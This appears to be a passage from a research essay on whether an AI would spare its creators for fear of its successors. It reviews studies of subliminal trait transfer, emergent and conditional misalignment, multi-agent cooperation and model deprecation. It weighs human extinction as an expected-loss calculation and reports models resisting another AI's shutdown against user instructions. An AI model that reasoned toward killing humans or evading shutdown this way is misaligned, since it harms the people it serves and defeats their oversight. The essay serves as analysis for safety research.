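Verification could let an AI build successors more safely. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a system that can rewrite itself to attach a proof to each change, which would make it possible to prove things about the system even as it keeps changing. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a weaker AI could check proofs supplied by its stronger successor. The difficulty is specifying what to prove. A programmer can state precisely that a program must never delete a certain file, but nobody knows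 how to state precisely that a neural network wants what its creator wants.

Restricting what successors can do avoids some of this difficulty. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests allowing the second agent to think but not to act. The first agent can then consider each proposed action separately, without giving general permission. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. But a successor is less useful if the first agent has to approve its every proposal, and a sufficiently capable one might talk the first agent into approving something harmful.

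The table below compares these precautions, starting from *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.9. A powerful successor with stray goals destroys the AI with probability 0.9 if the AI killed its creators, and 0.4 if it spared them. *L* is 10.

| Precaution | *q* | Expected loss if the AI killed its creators | How much sparing them would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Build no successor, with a 1 in 100 chance that someone else does | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
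| Verify successors, raising *k* to 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Keep nine out of ten successors too weak to be a threat | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Verify successors and keep nine out of ten too weak | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |

With these figures, any one of the precautions protects the AI better than sparing humans would. But the AI can do both, and sparing humans is still worthwhile in every row if *c* is 0.001 and in no row if *c* is 1. The table leaves out what the AI loses by taking the precautions. An AI that builds no successor loses everything the successor could have done for it, which could be far more than it would lose by keeping humans alive.

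### If control lasted forever

Assadi's proposal for AI property rights has the same weakness as the argument from successors, since he concedes that it would have little point if alignment stayed reliable forever. He conceded this after Filan objected to his suggestion that developers could train AIs to hand over most of their wages. Filan argued that developers who could do that could probably train AIs to do whatever the developers wanted, and would hardly need property rights for protection. He thought the rights might still help AIs deal with one another, but that human safety would not depend on them. Assadi expects alignment to drift, however, and his proposal becomes more useful as control gets worse.

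The argument from successors also works best when control is poor, but it depends on the AI's control over its successors, which will probably improve. The AI can reconsider at any time. It might spare humans for a century because it could not trust what it built, then learn to set its successors' goals and kill the humans. If some of its earlier creations had goals it did not intend and were out of its reach, it would still have a reason to hold back, but only until it had destroyed or corrected them all.

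## Experiments on what present models inherit and imitate

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI would spare its creators for fear of its successors. But developers train models on the outputs of other models, and researchers have measured which traits pass from one to the next. Others have had language models play games over several generations. This work gives a rough idea of *k*, the chance that a maker gives a successor the goals it intends. It also gives a rough idea of whether models follow the example of earlier ones, which could make Δ positive.

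AI models now do much of the engineering in AI research. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, judges that they can automate "a major component of AI R&D". He cites estimates by the evaluator METR that in 2023 models succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes, and that in 2026 they did so at tasks that take about 12 hours. Models are weaker at research whose results are hard to check, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In the training experiments below, humans chose what to teach and ran the training, so the results are about human makers, and an AI might do better at training a successor.

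### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers.
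3. They train a "student", usually another copy of the same model, on the answers that remain.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat", although cats never appeared in its new training data. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models but less consistent in open-weight models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists misalignment among the traits that can pass this way, and demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks.

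Salib argued that an AI would have to find its goal in its own neural network before it could pass the goal on. Subliminal learning suggests a way to avoid this step. An AI could train its successor on its own outputs, and the successor would pick up some of its dispositions even if the AI had never identified them. The successor would also pick up dispositions the AI would rather not pass on.

But the effect is much weaker when the student is a different model from its teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small models a liking for an animal and trained students on numbers those models generated. They compared these students with control students whose teacher had no such liking.

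| Student compared with teacher | Students that named the animal more than any control did | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 per cent | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47 per cent | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 per cent | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18 per cent | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14 per cent | 2.5 |

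These results show that the two models don't need to share their starting weights, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. But a successor more capable than its creator will often be larger or have a different design, as in the last two rows. This kind of inheritance works best when the successor is an exact copy, but an AI has little need for it then because the copy already has its goals.

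Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9 per cent when it was empty. Without any training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

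### Ten generations of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the procedure to ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and used them as teachers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on lists of numbers that each teacher produced. Each student produced the lists for training the next, which was also a fresh copy. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time. The first generation of students mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

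These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for having many answers that survived the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their answers that survived ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. In another lineage the preference disappeared at once, because the teacher answered mostly in words and left the student little to train on.

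An AI that relied on this method alone would have poor control over its distant successors, though it would have other methods, and passing on an owl preference through numbers alone is a hard case. The more worrying result for a careful maker is that the trait could persist even when the students' answers suggested it was gone. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls entirely, but its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as that of the owl-trained teachers. When they added the students' shift to the original model, still with no system prompt, it mentioned owls in about 19 per cent of answers.

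Better tools may help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method for finding and blocking such traits without knowing in advance what they are. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which proposes a mechanism for the effect, still calls it a mystery why some traits transfer and others do not.

Subliminal learning might also link an AI's choice to its successor's. If a willingness to destroy one's creators can pass through training data as a liking for owls does, an AI that notices this willingness in itself should expect it in a successor trained on its outputs. However, the willingness would pass on whether or not the AI acted on it, so an AI that follows causal decision theory would gain nothing by sparing its creators. The successor might also inherit the AI's goals, in which case the AI would lose little by being replaced.

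### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small change to a model's training can alter its conduct in unrelated areas. They trained models to write code with security holes that nobody had asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces the effect in four model families, including a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

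This means an AI that teaches its successor one habit may also teach it others. For example, a successor trained to deceive humans might also deceive the AI that trained it.

Attempts to fix misalignment can make it harder to detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave bad answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When told to format its answers as Python code, it gave bad answers 25 per cent of the time, and still did so 22.3 per cent of the time when only 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a question contained cues from coding.

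In another of their experiments, GPT-4o was trained on recipes that were poisonous if they contained fish and harmless otherwise. One recipe in five was poisonous. The model then gave bad answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and none to someone bored on a road trip. An AI checking whether its successor was safe would have to guess which of the millions of situations the successor might face resembled something in the successor's training.

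These results are also relevant to precedent. If an AI trains its successor on records of its own work, including how it disposed of its makers, the successor might become more hostile in general, and towards the AI in particular, without ever reasoning about precedents. Sparing the makers would then protect the AI by keeping that example out of the successor's training data.

This is speculative. Betley and colleagues trained models to behave badly, which is different from giving them a history of what another agent did. The AI could also remove the incriminating records, but it would have to be thorough, because Dubiński and colleagues found hidden effects when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code. If the successor began as a copy of the AI, even a perfect filter might not be enough, for the same reason that removing every word about cats doesn't stop a model from inheriting a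 preference for them.

### Strategies handed down in a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on cooperation over generations of language-model agents. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, may give up some of its units so that the other receives twice as many. The two never meet again, so a generous donor can gain only if others later reward its reputation. After 12 rounds the richer half survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. The game runs for ten generations.

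Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its units in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. With GPT-4o, average wealth fell slightly over the generations in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed rises in several runs, followed by collapses.

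The small differences between the first generations suggest that early conduct can have lasting effects, as the argument from successors requires. Five runs are too few to be sure, and the models are two years old.

Cooperation also depended on how much history a donor could see. A donor could normally see what its partner had last given, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and one step further back. When Vallinder and Hughes cut this to a single step, cooperation still grew with Claude, but by less, and it did not grow at all with Gemini. In the game between generations, an AI also needed to know more than its creator's last act.

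However, new agents in the donor game learn from the agents that ended up richest. AIs that learned from their predecessors in this way would copy one that killed its makers as readily as one that spared them, provided both prospered. Both probably would when sparing takes only a billionth of an AI's resources. The donor game also has no weaker party, because donors and recipients swap roles every round. It therefore cannot show whether models copy how an earlier model treated someone at its mercy, and no other published study seems to have tested this.

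Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, object more broadly that much research on norms among language models writes the agents' stakes into the prompt, so it cannot reveal what the models would care about otherwise. Agents in the donor game are told to end with as many units as possible and that the best half will survive. This matters less for the argument from successors, which is about any agent with something to lose, but it means the results provide little evidence about whether present models fear replacement.

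Some newer experiments let agents choose their rules openly. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on which to adopt. Every agent then sees the winning norm before deciding how to act and whom to punish. Such agents could adopt a rule to spare their creators, but they could just as easily adopt one that protected only AIs.

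One result is some evidence for the narrower rule. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight leading models acted to protect another AI from being shut down, against the user's instructions. Nobody had told them to protect it, and their only information about the other AI was that it existed and what it had done in past interactions with them. This is the closest any experiment comes to sparing, but the models were protecting another AI from humans.

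### What models think about copies of themselves

The argument does not need a record if an AI and its successor reason alike and the AI treats its own choice as evidence of what the successor will choose. Researchers have tested in several studies whether language models reason this way. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts a 2024 finding by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues that more capable models were more likely to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. In June 2025 another researcher found that every model he tried took only one box.

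Oesterheld's group has since turned its questions into a benchmark called DTBench. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 questions about predictors and copies that have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40 per cent on them. Another 130 questions ask which decision theory a model favours and have no correct answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of the 407 questions correctly. The best models therefore understand this kind of reasoning, though they may not act on it.

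In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put nine models in a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Six models never cooperated at 0 per cent and always did at 100, with most of the change happening by 80. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never above that. GPT-4o seemed to choose more or less at random. These percentages are rough because each decision was sampled only ten times.

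The models' written reasoning was mostly selfish. They cooperated because they expected a similar player to do the same, and seldom mentioned the total benefit to both players. The argument from successors is meant for agents that reason this way.

But the models were too easily persuaded that the other player was like them. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and models that judged the similarity for themselves tended to rate it high. An AI with this bias might spare its creators because it wrongly believed that its choice was linked to its successor's. The experiment also gives both players the same choice at the same moment, so it does not test whether a model would treat its choice about a weak creator as evidence of how a successor would later treat it.

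Training can change how a model reasons about copies of itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* trained Kimi K2.6 on a prisoner's dilemma against its own copies. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got 0. If only one defected, it got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Training rewarded each of 16 answers according to how well it did against the other 15. If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator averages about −0.07 points and a defector about 1.07, so training favours defection until every copy defects and scores 0.

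After training on the game, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. It also said 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a twin is irrational, which it had never said before. The researchers think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on this exact game, but other training with several agents could shift a model's views in the same direction. An AI that trained its successor in such a setting might remove the shared reasoning that was supposed to protect it.

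### What Anthropic does with retired models

Humans are also setting a precedent. In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to write a report to store with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

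Anthropic does not promise to keep old models running. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, notes the company's reason: the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says only that it "hopes" to make past models public again one day. Its commitments to preserve model weights would also end if the company ceased to exist, and they do not bind other developers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, calls the commitments "excellent first steps", beyond anything he has seen from other laboratories, but wants some form of access to old models to continue.

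Commitments to store models instead of deleting them could make it slightly safer for an AI to spare humans. They are less reassuring as an example for AIs to follow, because they concern how makers treat their creations and not the reverse. An AI could follow the example closely by scanning people's brains, interviewing them, and storing the scans without ever running them.

### An experiment on sparing

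A direct test would need three agents, Maker, Model and Successor. Model can destroy Maker to gain some points. Successor may later get the same power over Model, which has more points to lose.

The first half of the test would measure Δ by giving Successor one of two histories, identical except that Model spared Maker in one and destroyed it in the other, and counting how often Successor then destroyed Model. Researchers could add a version in which Model had written the history and might have lied. They could also test how Successor treats a stranger, borrowing from *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), in which agents play ten rounds in a group and then one round with nine strangers, after the agents that set an example have gone. If Successor spared the stranger too, it would have picked up a general habit of mercy and not just a way to reward Model.

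The second half would measure whether Model responds to the danger. Researchers would vary the chance that Successor ever gains power, sometimes setting it to zero. They would also let Model write Successor's goals and tell it how often Successor would follow them: never, half the time, nine times out of ten or always. If Model spares Maker out of fear, it should do so less often as its control over Successor improves, and stop once that control is complete. If it spares Maker just as often when it has nothing to fear, it has some other motive, such as a kindness that its developers trained into it. Present models have probably read open letters like Turchin's, so researchers should describe the game in neutral terms.

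A third version would train the Successors instead of giving them a written history. Researchers would train one group on the records of a Model that spared its Maker and another on the records of a Model that did not, after removing every mention of the Maker from both sets.

The test could detect only large effects. If Successor destroys Model about half the time, and sparing is worthwhile only when Δ exceeds 0.2, about 100 runs with each history would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a Δ of 0.2. Detecting a Δ of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4 million runs with each history. If sparing means giving up a billionth of what an AI could lose, and *q* is 1 in 100, sparing becomes worthwhile at a Δ of about 1 in 10 million, which would take about 400 trillion runs with each history to detect.
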